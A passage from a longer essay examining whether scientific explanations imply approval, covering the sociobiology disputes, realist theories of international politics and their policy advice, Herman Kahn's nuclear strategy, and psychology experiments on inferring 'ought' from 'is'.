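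Wilson wanted biology to help write the moral code, so he couldn't fairly tell critics that his biology had no moral implications, and they were right to look for his values in it. But they were mostly wrong about what those values were. He wanted less war, fewer births and, in the magazine article, "more encompassing forms of altruism and social justice". In *On Human Nature* he also called both an extreme social Darwinist's world and an anarchist's biologically impossible.

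### Water at a scientific meeting

The charges lost their qualifications as other people repeated them. Wilson reported in *BioScience* that one professor in the study group had told the *Crimson* that sociobiology was "not a racist doctrine", though any kind of genetic determinism could feed other kinds, including racist ones. Students in the Committee Against Racism meanwhile cited the group's work in leaflets calling the book "dangerously racist". The committee admitted in its *Crimson* article that Wilson said nothing explicit about race.

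In February 1978, Wilson came to speak about sociobiology at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Washington. Protesters took over the stage and poured water over his head. *E.O. Wilson's Sociobiology and the Marxist Response* recounts that they accused him of all forms of bigotry, including racism and sexism. Gould, a fellow panelist, condemned the attack. In under three years, the claim that racists might use this kind of theory had become the claim that Wilson was a racist. Only the later claim attributed approval of racism to him, and the evidence for it was much weaker.

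### *The Selfish Gene*

Richard Dawkins, unlike Wilson, put his disclaimer in the first chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976). "I am not advocating a morality based on evolution," he wrote, explaining that he was describing how things had evolved, not how people ought to behave. He ended the original edition by urging humans to rebel against their genes.

Richard Dawkins's "selfish" genes can produce generous animals. *Time* illustrated this with a joke by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who offered to lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. A brother shares about half of one's genes and a cousin about an eighth, so either rescue would save about as many copies of Haldane's genes as his death would destroy. *Time* summed this up as "altruism is actually genetic selfishness", which makes the altruist sound like a fraud. But the altruist in the joke really would die for his brothers.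 "Selfish" describes only the gene, and means that the gene leads to more copies of itself.

The philosopher Mary Midgley attacked Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* in 1979 for encouraging a bleak view of human motives. Dawkins answered that he had defined selfishness by its effects and had made no claim about anyone's psychology. Other readers took the book as guidance, or as bad news. Dawkins wrote in 2006 that he was mortified to learn it was a favourite of Jeffrey Skilling, the former head of the fraudulent energy company Enron, who had reportedly found a social Darwinist message in it. A teacher once wrote to him about a pupil who was in tears after reading it, convinced that life was empty. The book may have made selfishness more acceptable to Skilling, but it plainly didn't have that effect on the pupil.

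Dawkins had unintentionally helped such readers. Next to his disclaimer he advised people to "try to teach generosity and altruism, because we are born selfish". Here "selfish" describes people in the everyday sense, which he had asked readers to set aside. In the thirtieth-anniversary edition he disowned the line and asked readers to mentally delete it. These cases show that a prominent disclaimer can fail, but not how often. Psychologists have since tried to measure that with experiments.

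### *A Natural History of Rape*

In 2000 the biologist Randy Thornhill and the anthropologist Craig Palmer published *A Natural History of Rape*. They disputed the view, common among social scientists, that men rape to dominate women, with little or no sexual motive, and only where their culture teaches it. They proposed instead that natural selection may have given men a psychological adaptation for rape, as it gave male scorpionflies a clamp for the purpose, or that rape may be a by-product of other adaptations, such as men's desire for many partners. They thought there was not yet enough evidence to choose between the two hypotheses.

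Thornhill and Palmer warned readers about the naturalistic fallacy on the fifth and sixth pages of *A Natural History of Rape*. In *The Evolutionary Biology of Rape*, an essay for the Austrian arts festival Ars Electronica, they complained that people still took them to be saying that rape is good because it is natural. One witness told a US congressional hearing that the book threatened the moral fabric on which America was founded. Readers who took the book as approval were mistaken, since Thornhill and Palmer had written that they wanted to eradicate rape.

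But Thornhill and Palmer stretched the naturalistic fallacy to cover other complaints, including the objection that their book excuses rapists. That objection depends on a different premise, that people are not to blame for what their biology makes them do, and someone can accept that premise while thinking rape is evil. They gave a better answer when they said that no behaviour is inevitable on their theory. A man who understands his impulses and still gives in to them might even deserve more blame.

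Other objections had nothing to do with the fallacy. Thornhill and Palmer believed that a woman's dress might affect her risk of rape, and that prevention programmes should take such risks into account, although a victim's clothing should never reduce the rapist's punishment. A critic can question the evidence for this advice, or fear that juries will blame victims for their clothing, whatever the book recommends. The biologists Jerry Coyne and Andrew Berry questioned whether an earlier study contained the data that Thornhill and Palmer cited about victims' distress. Thornhill and Palmer replied appropriately by inviting readers to check the study.

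### When the disclaimer becomes a shield

Sociobiologists' defence has become standard teaching. A Macmillan biology textbook explains that the controversy was so intense because of "false impressions" that sociobiology resembled social Darwinism and eugenics. It calls the subject an objective science and tells students not to conflate "what is" with "what ought to be". This answers the charge that sociobiologists approve of what they explain, but leaves out the charges that their science was weak and that others would misuse it.

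The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, who is not related to Edward, thought many of his colleagues misused this defence. David Sloan Wilson, Dietrich and Clark (2003), in *On the inappropriate use of the naturalistic fallacy in evolutionary psychology*, argued that evolutionary psychologists are "themselves confused about the naturalistic fallacy" and use it to cut off legitimate ethical discussion. They thought biologists could discuss the ethics of evolved behaviour constructively, partly by showing that ethical behaviour evolves too.

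Thornhill and Palmer's essay is a good example of what a blanket appeal to the fallacy would rule out. They cite research suggesting that boys who grow up in poverty or without their fathers are likelier to become rapists, and they propose taxes that reduce inequality and tax credits for divorced fathers who live near their sons. Written out, the first proposal goes roughly like this:

- Descriptive premise: Growing up in poverty makes some boys likelier to become rapists.
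- Bridge premise: People ought to reduce the causes of rape where they can do so at reasonable cost.
- Normative conclusion: Societies ought to reduce child poverty.

The form of this argument is fine. But if Thornhill and Palmer may combine their science with a moral premise, their critics may do the same and reach conclusions the two men dislike. The critics have to defend their premises, but accusing them of the fallacy doesn't show that those premises are false.

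In *Beyond Essentialist Fallacies*, the philosopher Rebekka Hufendiek makes a related objection to evolutionary psychologists who portray their critics as rejecting biology for ideological reasons. Her main example is Martie Haselton's *Hormonal* (2018), which argues that hormones nudge women to go "mate shopping" on their fertile days. Early in the book, Haselton writes that some people believe any biological explanation of women's behaviour will hold women back. Hufendiek thinks most critics would first have asked about the evidence. An author who casts them as enemies of biology can look like Galileo facing the Church without answering their objections.

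Hufendiek also distinguishes three conclusions that people draw from the premise that a trait is natural, namely that nobody can change it, that nobody should change it, and that it is good for those who have it. Only the last two are potential cases of the naturalistic fallacy. The first is about what is possible, and it is false for many natural traits. For example, people have found ways to alter human fertility, although it depends heavily on genes. Haselton tells women they can decide whether to follow their hormones, so she is not claiming that they should. Hufendiek objects instead to the suggestion that women could ignore a taste for dominant men but hardly unlearn it. Edward Wilson's critics had a similar worry about his forecast for men and politics, and warning readers that what is natural is not necessarily right does not address it.

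Hufendiek grants that some people reject biology too quickly. She cites the philosopher Carla Fehr, who met "outright hostility" from some feminist scholars merely for lecturing on evolution and gender. So it would be unfair to treat every disclaimer as a way to avoid criticism. Thornhill and Palmer's disclaimer was the right response to people who thought they had praised rape, but it didn't address critics who wanted better data.

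### Motives and politics

The sociologist Ullica Segerstråle interviewed many of the participants for *Defenders of the Truth* (2000), her history of the controversy. She found moral aims on both sides. Wilson, who grew up a Southern Baptist, hoped that evolution could take over religion's role in explaining morality. Lewontin and his allies believed that bad biology had helped cause terrible crimes and that scientists had a duty to expose it before it did so again. They therefore looked for the worst use anyone could make of Wilson's sentences and tended to hold him responsible for it. But Segerstråle thought their scientific objections were sincere, and she concluded that each side believed it was defending the truth.

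The critics did not all agree with one another. The anthropologist Anthony Leeds signed both the first letter and the *BioScience* article, but a year later, in *Sociobiology, Anti-Sociobiology, and Human Nature*, Leeds (1977) called Wilson's genetic determinism simple-minded and his own group's position "extreme environmentalism". The letter had suggested that human universals lie mainly in eating, excreting and sleeping. Leeds wrote that he had strongly objected to including this sentence, and pointed out that geese share those habits.

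Psychologists have since tested the suspicion that evolutionary research attracts conservatives. Tybur, Miller and Gangestad (2007), in *Testing the Controversy*, surveyed 168 American doctoral students in psychology, 31 of whom took an evolutionary approach. Those 31 were much less conservative than the American public and no more conservative than the other students. Lyle and Smith (2012), in *How Conservative Are Evolutionary Anthropologists?*, found much the same among 271 anthropology students, 86 of them evolutionary. On a scale from −3 (very conservative) to +3 (very liberal), the evolutionary students averaged 2.14 on social issues and the others 2.05. On economic issues the averages were 0.99 and 1.21. The groups differed most clearly on a significantly higher minimum wage, which both supported, though the evolutionary students did so less strongly.

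The samples are small, and only about a quarter of the people Lyle and Smith contacted took part. The students also answered some thirty years after Wilson's book, so their politics are no guide to his. Still, if evolutionary explanations of behaviour mostly expressed conservative politics, these groups should have been more conservative. But the surveys measure only what researchers believe, and the study group wrote in 1976 that its complaint was about what other people do with researchers' theories.

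## Why are realist theories of international politics read as advice to states?

Realist theories explain world politics by states' pursuit of power or security in the absence of a world government. Many realists have explained why states compete for power and then advised particular states on how to do it, sometimes in the same book. Critics who read realism as advice can therefore often quote the realists themselves, whereas Edward Wilson's critics had to supply the premise that turned his biology into a defence of the status quo.

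### From fear to rivalry

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the argument one of its starkest forms in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). It has roughly these steps:

1. No government stands above states, so a state under attack has nobody it can count on for rescue.
2. Every great power has weapons it could use against the others.
3. No state can be certain what another intends, and a friendly neighbour may have a hostile government in ten years.
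4. States want above all to survive, and they plan rationally for it.
5. Under these conditions a state is safest when it is much stronger than its rivals.
6. Great powers therefore look for chances to gain power at one another's expense.

Suppose two neighbouring states have 100 tanks each and want only to keep what they have. One buys 50 more in case the other turns hostile. The other sees the tanks but can't tell why its neighbour bought them, so it buys 50 too. Both have now paid for 50 tanks without gaining any advantage, and each has new evidence that its neighbour is arming, though neither wants a war. Mearsheimer calls this kind of situation "genuinely tragic".

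All six steps are descriptive claims, including the fourth, which is about what states want. They amount to advice only with the added premise that a state should do what its survival requires. Some realists state that premise themselves, while others leave it to the reader.

Realists also disagree about the last two steps. The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's book, explains that defensive realists expect states to struggle for power until they feel reasonably secure, while offensive realists such as Mearsheimer expect them to continue until they dominate. Defensive realists usually argue that other states will join forces against one that grabs too much power. So two realists can agree about anarchy, fear and survival and still give a government opposite advice about whether to expand.

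*Offensive Realism*, a review in the Jesuit magazine *America*, called Mearsheimer's argument clear "if grim". That is fair, since Mearsheimer regrets what he predicts, but a theorist can regret that states compete for power and still advise them on how to win.

### Carr and the Munich Agreement

E. H. Carr spent twenty years in the British Foreign Office before he became a professor and wrote *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). In it, he accused thinkers he called utopians of trusting in the League of Nations, international law and public opinion while neglecting power. The political scientist Peter Wilson (2009), in *E.H. Carr's The Twenty Years' Crisis*, calls appeasement "the chief policy recommendation of the book". Britain had given up appeasing Germany before the book came out.

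Carr's support is plainest where he discusses the Munich Agreement of September 1938, in which Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany take Czechoslovakia's border regions. His argument goes roughly like this:

- Descriptive premise: The power relations of Europe made it inevitable that Czechoslovakia would lose territory, and eventually its independence.
- Bridge premise: If a loss is inevitable, it is better for it to come through negotiation than through war.
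- Normative conclusion: The settlement at Munich was preferable to a war.

The bridge premise is reasonable, and Carr comes close to stating it. The problem is the word "inevitable". Fox (1985), in *E. H. Carr and political realism*, points out that Carr considered only power relations within Europe. Power outside Europe would have been irrelevant only if Germany could have won a short war. Carr introduced his first premise with "if", but he gave readers little reason to doubt it. He also went beyond prudence by finding a moral element in the agreement, because the powers had appealed to national self-determination.

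Carr cut these passages from the second edition, published in 1946. In the new preface he admitted to removing "two or three passages relating to current controversies" but wrote that he had left the work substantially as it was. Fox calls this "somewhat disingenuous", since the changes were few and small but not unimportant. Someone who read only the later edition could easily have taken Carr for a more detached analyst than he had been in 1939.

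Critics were therefore right that Carr favoured appeasement, but whether he favoured Hitler is a separate question. According to Chatham House's *E. H. Carr and nationalism between the wars* (2021), he thought, as the economist John Maynard Keynes did, that the Versailles treaty had treated Germany harshly, and he did not admire Nazism. Miller (1991), in *E.H. Carr*, notes, however, that Carr quoted *Mein Kampf* often and usually with approval or at least respect. Many critics, Miller reports, accused Carr of "mistaking power for destiny". This describes the weakness of the Munich passage well, whether or not Carr liked the side he expected to win.

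Carr wrote that political science is the science of what ought to be as well as of what is, and that realism on its own lacks "a ground for action". Peter Wilson says that Carr wanted a planned, socialist order, thought it was beginning to emerge, and considered it his job to help it develop. In Wilson's view, the reality Carr analysed was partly what he observed and partly what he wished to bring about.

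The word "realist" has added to the confusion. *E. H. Carr and Alfred Zimmern* (Rood, 2025) reports that it became a label for hard-headed thinkers about foreign affairs in 1935–36, when the League was failing to stand up to Italy and Germany. Ministers were soon proudly using it for appeasement. Alfred Zimmern, one of Carr's targets, objected that everyone in politics had always been supposed to be a realist. The classicist Gilbert Murray thought "utopian" and "realist" were "question-begging epithets" with no place in a serious book. They had a point, since few people will admit to being unrealistic. A reader who hears a policy called realist may take this as a recommendation before hearing any argument for it.

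### Morgenthau and Waltz

Hans Morgenthau, who had fled Nazi Europe, wrote in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) that international politics, like all politics, is a struggle for power. Many readers thought he was championing that struggle. In the preface to a later edition, he complained that people still accused him of indifference to morality, despite abundant evidence to the contrary.

Morgenthau did mean to give advice, though. In the second edition he wrote that realism has a normative element as well as a theoretical one, and he called prudence, which he defined as weighing the consequences of alternative actions, "the supreme virtue in politics". He compared actual foreign policy to a photograph and his theory to a painted portrait. Like the portrait, the theory leaves out accidents and mistakes. It shows what a rational policy would look like, and he thought a rational policy was a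 good one.

Hans Morgenthau publicly opposed the Vietnam War from its early stages. In a 1965 article, "We Are Deluding Ourselves in Vietnam", he argued that China's influence in Asia was mainly political and cultural, so the United States could not contain it by fighting a local war on China's edge. The Johnson administration dropped him as a consultant to the Defense Department. Morgenthau wanted states to use power where it served their interests, and he thought this war did not serve America's. Readers who expected a theorist of power to support a great power's wars had misunderstood his premise.

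Kenneth Waltz tried to keep explanation and advice further apart. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979) he compared states to firms in a market. An economist can explain why competition pushes firms to cut costs without knowing what any particular firm will do next year. Waltz likewise wanted to explain why balances of power keep forming. He said that explaining the decisions of particular governments required a separate theory of foreign policy, and noted that the theory of gravity doesn't explain the wayward path of a falling leaf either.

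A government can still draw a practical conclusion from Waltz's theory. He wrote that states which do not help themselves, or do so less effectively than others, will fail to prosper and will expose themselves to danger, so a government that wants its country to prosper has a reason to practice self-help. Waltz also gave plenty of advice himself, but usually in other works. In a 1981 paper subtitled "More May Be Better", he argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons could make the world more stable, and in 2012 he published an article titled "Why Iran Should Get the Bomb". Readers are right to attribute that view to him, but it comes from these works, because his theory doesn't imply it without further claims about how nuclear-armed states behave.

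### Mearsheimer's "should"

In the opening chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, Mearsheimer explicitly describes offensive realism as mainly a descriptive theory but also a prescriptive one. He writes that states should follow it because it outlines the best way to survive in a dangerous world.

He then considers the objection that there is no point in telling great powers what to do if the system leaves them no choice. He answers that they sometimes act against the theory, though not often, and that they suffer for it. "If they want to survive," he concludes, "great powers should always act like good offensive realists."

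This "should" works like the one in Curry's example of the Number 4 train. It applies to states if they want to survive, as Mearsheimer plainly assumes they do, and leaves open whether their survival is worth the harm to anyone else. Readers are right that he advises states to compete for power, but wrong if they conclude that he thinks a world of such states is a good one.

He has fairly consistently given weaker states the same advice. In 1993 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Ukraine should keep the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, because it could not otherwise deter Russia and no other country would reliably protect it. Ukraine gave them up. In 2000 he published a newspaper article titled "India Needs the Bomb".

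### Ukraine

In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, Mearsheimer wrote "Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault", also for *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that the United States and its European allies were mostly responsible for the crisis because they had tried to pull Ukraine into the West by enlarging NATO and the European Union and by promoting democracy. He reasoned that a great power will not tolerate a hostile alliance on its border, and recommended making Ukraine a neutral buffer, as Austria had been during the Cold War. He repeated the argument when Russia invaded the rest of the country in February 2022.

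Critics disputed the causal claim. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow, replied in 2014 that NATO had also expanded in years when Russia cooperated with the West, so expansion could not explain why Russia turned hostile when it did. He attributed the change to Vladimir Putin's troubles at home. Others later cited Putin's 2021 essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians are one people, which suggests an imperial motive. Other evidence supports Mearsheimer. NATO declared in 2008 that Ukraine would one day become a member, and American diplomats had warned that Russians well beyond Putin's circle would see membership as a threat. Both motives may have been at work, and it is not yet settled how much each mattered.

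Other critics accused Mearsheimer of justifying the invasion. In the first days of the war, Russia's foreign ministry circulated his 2014 article on Twitter, and the historian Anne Applebaum wondered publicly whether Moscow had taken its story from American academics like him. The ministry's post shows that Russian officials found the article useful as propaganda, but not that it influenced the decision to invade. Russian leaders had complained about NATO long before 2014.

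Defenders replied that explaining an action does not excuse it. Mearsheimer wrote in *The Economist* in March 2022 that Putin had undoubtedly started the war and was responsible for how Russia was waging it. His 1993 advice also counts against the idea that he wanted Russia to dominate Ukraine.

The reply only partly succeeds, because Mearsheimer's language did more than explain. The word "fault" implies blame, and in the 2014 article he also told Ukrainians of the "sad truth" that "might often makes right when great-power politics are at play". He presumably meant that the strong tend to get their way, but the proverb "might makes right" is about who is justified.

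Mearsheimer also treats the two sides differently. Putin's decision to invade was a much more immediate cause of the war than any NATO summit, but Mearsheimer describes Russia's reaction as what any great power would do and Western policy as an avoidable mistake. A park ranger talks this way when telling campers not to leave food out for bears. This makes sense as advice, and Mearsheimer was writing mainly for Western readers, who could change only Western policy. But people don't hold bears responsible for what they do, and readers who hear Russia's conduct described as a fixed fact of nature may well start to blame Russia less, even though Mearsheimer says that Putin is responsible.

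### Campaigning against what states do

In September 2002, while the American government prepared to invade Iraq, 33 scholars of international relations, including Waltz and Mearsheimer, signed an advertisement in *The New York Times*, *War with Iraq Is Not in America's National Interest* (2002). They accepted that war is sometimes necessary and that Saddam Hussein was a tyrant. They opposed the war on the premise that "military force should be used only when it advances U.S. national interests", which they argued this war would not do. They recommended vigilant containment instead.

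The following February, one of the organisers sent the advertisement to President Bush with a covering letter, *Letter to President Bush from University of Chicago Political Science Professors* (2003), which described all 33 signatories as "hard-nosed" students of their subject. Thirteen years after the first advertisement, every signatory still alive signed a second one in *The New York Times*. *The Iran Nuclear Agreement Is in America's National Interest* (2015) supported the nuclear deal with Iran, partly because it made war less likely. These campaigns are evidence against the view that realists explain war because they like it.

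The political scientist Ido Oren thinks the campaigns create a different problem. In *The Unrealism of Contemporary Realism* (2009), he asks why realists try to influence policy if they believe in a real world that political thought cannot affect. He also asks whether they have refuted their own theory. If states behave as realists say, realists should seldom need to oppose what their governments do, yet realists opposed the wars in Vietnam and Iraq.

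Waltz can explain why states sometimes act against his theory, since he never claimed to predict particular decisions. So can Morgenthau, who never meant his theory to match every case. Mearsheimer's answer, that great powers only occasionally act against the theory, is easier to challenge. Vietnam and Iraq were two of America's largest wars since 1945, and a theory of great powers that treats both as exceptions leaves out a good deal. He could add that neither war put America's survival at risk, so the international system left it free to make these mistakes. That seems right, but it also means that a strong state has considerable freedom to choose, including to be more restrained than its rivals. Realists' advice would be pointless without some such freedom.

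Oren blames the ambition to study politics the way natural scientists study nature, as an object separate from the observer. Unlike planets, ministers can read theories about what they do, including Mearsheimer's, so realists may help to produce the rivalry they describe. Oren does not conclude that realism is hopeless, but he urges realists to return to Carr's view that "political thought is itself a form of political action". A realist who took this advice could no longer answer every moral objection by saying that the theory is only descriptive.

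### Herman Kahn and the unthinkable

Herman Kahn, a physicist and nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, provoked a fiercer reaction than any of the realists. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he asked what would happen if deterrence failed. One of his tables matched numbers of American dead with the time the economy would need to recover, from 2 million dead and one year to 160 million dead and a century. He called these outcomes "tragic but distinguishable". He also proposed grading food by its radioactivity and giving one of the more contaminated grades only to people over forty or fifty, since most of them would die of something else before the radiation gave them cancer.

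James Newman, reviewing Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* in *Scientific American* in 1961, called it "a moral tract on mass murder" and claimed to doubt that Kahn existed. The magazine's editor turned down Kahn's offer of an article in reply, and Kahn published his answer as a book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). He argued that refusing to discuss an evil can help to preserve it. He wrote that forced prostitution had lasted so long in Victorian England partly because respectable people would not talk about it. When critics complained of the icy rationality of strategists like him, he was tempted to ask whether they would prefer "a warm, human error".

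Kahn's main premise was that a war that kills 20 million people is less bad than one that kills 100 million, and that governments should prepare accordingly. Hardly anyone could deny the first claim. A government can plan shelters and food supplies for a war that might happen despite every effort to avoid it without endorsing the war, just as a hospital can plan a burns unit without endorsing fires.

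But Kahn also wanted the United States to be able to threaten a nuclear first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. The Soviets would believe the threat only if they thought American leaders expected the United States to survive retaliation, and shelters would help persuade them. Critics were therefore right to hear a willingness to fight a nuclear war in some circumstances, and the threats of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* raise a similar problem. Newman was wrong to treat this willingness as enthusiasm for killing. A more serious worry would have been that leaders who learned to distinguish 20 million deaths from 100 million might come to find the smaller number tolerable. Kahn's defense of open discussion doesn't remove that worry, because it doesn't show how thinking about nuclear war affects the people who have to decide.

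### Whose survival?

Sociobiologists mostly rejected the premise that what is natural is good, so they could fairly complain when critics attributed it to them. The premise that connects realist theory to advice is usually that states should act prudently, and realists often hold it themselves. Morgenthau calls prudence a virtue, Mearsheimer relies on it when he says what states "should" do, and the signatories of 2002 appealed to it in a newspaper. None of them can answer an objection to their advice by accusing the critic of confusing "is" with "ought".

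Prudence is a much better premise than "what is natural is good", but what is prudent depends on what a government is trying to protect. Mearsheimer assumes that a state puts its own survival first, since a state that no longer exists can't pursue any other goal. States don't always behave that way. East Germany voted in 1990 to join West Germany and ceased to exist, and Czechoslovakia's leaders peacefully divided it in two at the end of 1992. The citizens of both countries outlived their states. A government that cares more about its people than about the state may have good reason to accept a union, a treaty or a risk that Mearsheimer's premise would rule out.

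## What do experiments show about moving from "is" to "ought"?

Whether planning for nuclear war makes leaders find 20 million deaths tolerable is a psychological question that Herman Kahn's writings can't answer. Edward Wilson's critics also made a claim about readers when they wrote that theories like his made inequality look legitimate. Psychologists have tested related claims on students and other volunteers, using texts on subjects including pizza and rape. Most of these experiments measure whether participants think someone approves of something or find it morally acceptable themselves, and few measure what participants do afterward.

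### Guessing what an author thinks

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, which they presented as another student's exam answer. Some essays defended Castro and others criticised him. Some readers learned the writer had been free to choose a side, and others that the exam question had dictated it. All then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). A second experiment repeated this with opening statements for a college debate, where a team adviser had either assigned the side or left it to the speaker.

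| Text | Who picked the side | Pro-Castro text | Anti-Castro text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answer | Writer | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam answer | Examiner | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate statement | Writer | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Debate statement | Adviser | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

The gap in those rows was about half as large as when the writer had a free choice. It would have been close to zero if readers had fully discounted the assigned texts. Readers did understand that the writers had little choice. In the debate experiment, those who read an assigned defence of Castro rated the writer's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom.

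Jones and Harris suspected that readers found it hard to believe anyone could produce such arguments without partly believing them. So in a third experiment, with 125 men, the speaker had a list of ready-made arguments to draw on. The men heard a recorded speech for or against racial segregation and still attributed its position to the speaker, whether or not he had chosen it. Researchers replicated the effect for over 30 years, mostly with American students, according to *Possible Explanations*, a Carleton College teaching page.

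However, a defence of Castro argues for something, while a forecast of an AI race may not argue for one at all. These results are evidence that readers give too little weight to a good reason not to infer an attitude. They are weaker evidence that readers infer approval from plain description.

In one variation of the debate experiment, sixteen readers saw a balanced statement by a speaker whose adviser had supposedly asked for an attack on Castro. They rated the speaker at about 40, almost as favourable to Castro as someone who had defended him on instructions. Seven readers who thought the adviser had asked for a defence rated a balanced speaker at 33. Readers who expect condemnation may therefore mistake an even-handed account for sympathy, and they could misread a calm forecast of a disaster in the same way. However, the groups were too small to do more than suggest this.

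*Accounting for Evil and Cruelty* (Miller, Gordon and Buddie, 1999) tested how people respond to explanations of harmful behaviour. Some participants read a social-psychological explanation, which traced the behaviour to the situation the wrongdoers were in, and others read one that traced it to the wrongdoers' character. Those who read about the situation judged the researcher to be more condoning. However, *Excuse and justification* (Pleasants, 2021) reports that they did not become more lenient themselves. Similarly, the journalist who is appalled by the race that an author supposedly wants attributes an attitude to the author without sharing it.

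Condoning is weaker than approving. Pleasants distinguishes excusing people, which means blaming them less for doing wrong, from justifying their actions, which means claiming they weren't wrong. Someone can believe that a researcher excuses killers without believing that she favours killing. The finding therefore fits the complaint that Mearsheimer blames Russia too little better than the complaint that AI forecasters want a race.

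Readers who infer an attitude from an explanation may also have some basis for doing so. In *When do circumstances excuse?*, Cullen found that people's moral attitudes often predict which explanations they prefer. For instance, highly prejudiced participants were much more likely to explain a sexual encounter between two men by something outside the men's control, such as a stressful event earlier that day.

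### Explaining and reading explanations

Miller and his co-authors also asked some participants to explain the harmful behaviour themselves. Those who did this before judging the wrongdoers were more lenient than those who judged first. Reading a psychologist's explanation did not make people more lenient in these studies.

Experiments on child labour support the same conclusion. In *Account-giving for a corporate transgression influences moral judgment* (2003), among 324 students, those who had to explain a corporation's use of child labour condemned it less than those who only read about it. In a follow-up with 101 students, those who wrote a justification condoned the practice more than those who wrote a denial that the company had harmed anyone. The proposed reason is that some kinds of account make people think harder about the misdeed.

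If this carries over to AI, the people whose judgement is most at risk may be those who work out why a sensible government would race, including forecasters and officials who plan for a race. The worry about Kahn would likewise apply more to nuclear planners than to readers of his book. But the finding may not carry over to a forecaster who dreads a race, because the students in the child-labour experiments were writing on a company's behalf and the forecaster has no such client.

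Reading a text for a few minutes may also be too little to change someone's mind. Pleasants, who has taught a course on the Holocaust and genocide for many years, has the impression that some students become more forgiving of perpetrators after studying situational explanations. He has no control group, but his students spend far longer on the explanations than participants in laboratory experiments do.

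### From typical to good

Tworek and Cimpian (2016) asked why people so readily judge that whatever is typical is also good. They proposed that the answer lies in how people explain things:

1. People notice a regularity, such as giving roses on Valentine's Day.
2. They explain it with whatever comes to mind first, which is usually an inherent feature of the thing itself. Roses are beautiful.
3. This makes the custom seem necessary, as though people could hardly have chosen another flower.
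4. What seems necessary comes to seem right, so people ought to give roses.

Tworek and Cimpian write that the real reason people give roses on Valentine's Day has more to do with businesses needing a flower they could import in bulk in February. Someone who knows this can easily imagine the holiday with different flowers, and has less reason to think people should give roses.

Five studies with 629 people tested the idea. In one, 122 adults read short factual reports, such as that 94% of Americans eat pizza, and rated whether this should be so. Those who generally preferred to explain things by their inherent features gave somewhat higher ratings (a correlation of 0.30). Among 112 other adults, the link held for typical behaviour such as giving roses, but not for untypical behaviour such as giving sweaters. It also appeared in 80 children aged four to seven, with a correlation of 0.45.

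Correlations don't establish cause, so Tworek and Cimpian then tried to change how people explained things. Before rating the reports about pizza and the like, some of 267 adults considered strongly worded statements that customs are accidents of history or marketing. Their approval averaged 5.45 on a nine-point scale, against 5.78 for a control group. In the last study, 48 children heard that brides wear white either because white is really bright or because an important queen once did. Across several such facts, the children's approval averaged 0.74 after explanations based on inherent features and 0.66 after historical ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The historical explanations lowered approval partly because they made the customs seem easier to change.

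These differences are small, and everyone in the pizza studies read that the behaviour was common. There was no comparison group to measure how much people would have approved of eating pizza without that information. So the studies are fairly good evidence that the type of explanation affects approval, but they don't establish that describing a behaviour raises approval of it.

Few replications are on record. Tworek and Cimpian repeated their study of roses and sweaters with 168 people, after registering their plan, and got the same result. The result did not appear in another version, in which the typical and untypical behaviours differed less in how common they were. FORRT's *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a single attempt by other researchers, which partially reproduced the first study.

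It is hard to tell what this implies for warnings about AI. The competitive-pressure argument might not encourage acceptance of a race, because it explains the race by the circumstances governments face rather than by their inherent features. But those circumstances are hard to escape, unlike the historical accidents in the experiments. If people approve of something because it seems necessary, the argument could have the same effect as an explanation by inherent features. A story in which a committee votes 6–4 to carry on might have less of this effect, because readers can see how close the vote was.

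### Genes and blame

Other researchers have tested whether people infer that what is natural is acceptable, the inference Edward Wilson and his critics argued about. Ismail, Martens and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring the Effects of the Naturalistic Fallacy*, had some people read that humans kill bugs for genetic reasons and others read that humans learn to do it from experience. Those who read the genetic explanation found killing bugs more morally acceptable, but did not reliably kill more bugs when given the chance. In a second study, men who read a genetic explanation of male promiscuity reported less interest in long-term commitment than men who read that experience causes it.

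Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005), in *Explaining Away Responsibility*, found a similar pattern for blame. Participants read about people who had behaved badly and excused them more when the explanation was physiological, such as a chemical imbalance, than when it was an experience, such as having abusive parents.

People who move from "is" to "ought" may be supplying a premise that links the two. In *Functional Explanations Link Gender Essentialism and Normativity*, Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo (2024) proposed that people do this when they go from "men and women differ innately" to how individual men and women ought to be. They traced the premise to a common assumption about biology and to functional explanations, which explain a trait by what it is for. Someone who thinks a trait has a purpose may conclude that a person without it is falling short.

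If people who read a genetic explanation are more accepting than people who read a social one, the genetic text may have increased acceptance or the social text may have reduced it. To find out which, researchers need a group that reads neither.

Dar-Nimrod, Heine and colleagues (2011), in *Do Scientific Theories Affect Men’s Evaluations of Sex Crimes?*, included one. They wanted to test the charge that evolutionary psychology gives men an excuse for sexual misconduct. Male students at the University of British Columbia took what looked like a reading test. One group read that evolution had led men to seek many partners, another that differences in sexual behaviour come from unequal social roles, and a control group read about overweight pets. In an apparently separate task, the men set bail of between $50 and $1,000 for a man whom police had arrested for trying to buy sex. Fifty-six men's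 answers counted, and the averages, in Canadian dollars, were:

| Text | Average bail |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary | $301 |
| Control (pets) | $267 |
| Social | $462 |

Bail was slightly higher after the evolutionary text than after the article about pets, though the difference could easily be chance. If the evolutionary text had led readers to excuse the man, bail should have been lower. Only the social text made a clear difference, and it made the men harsher.

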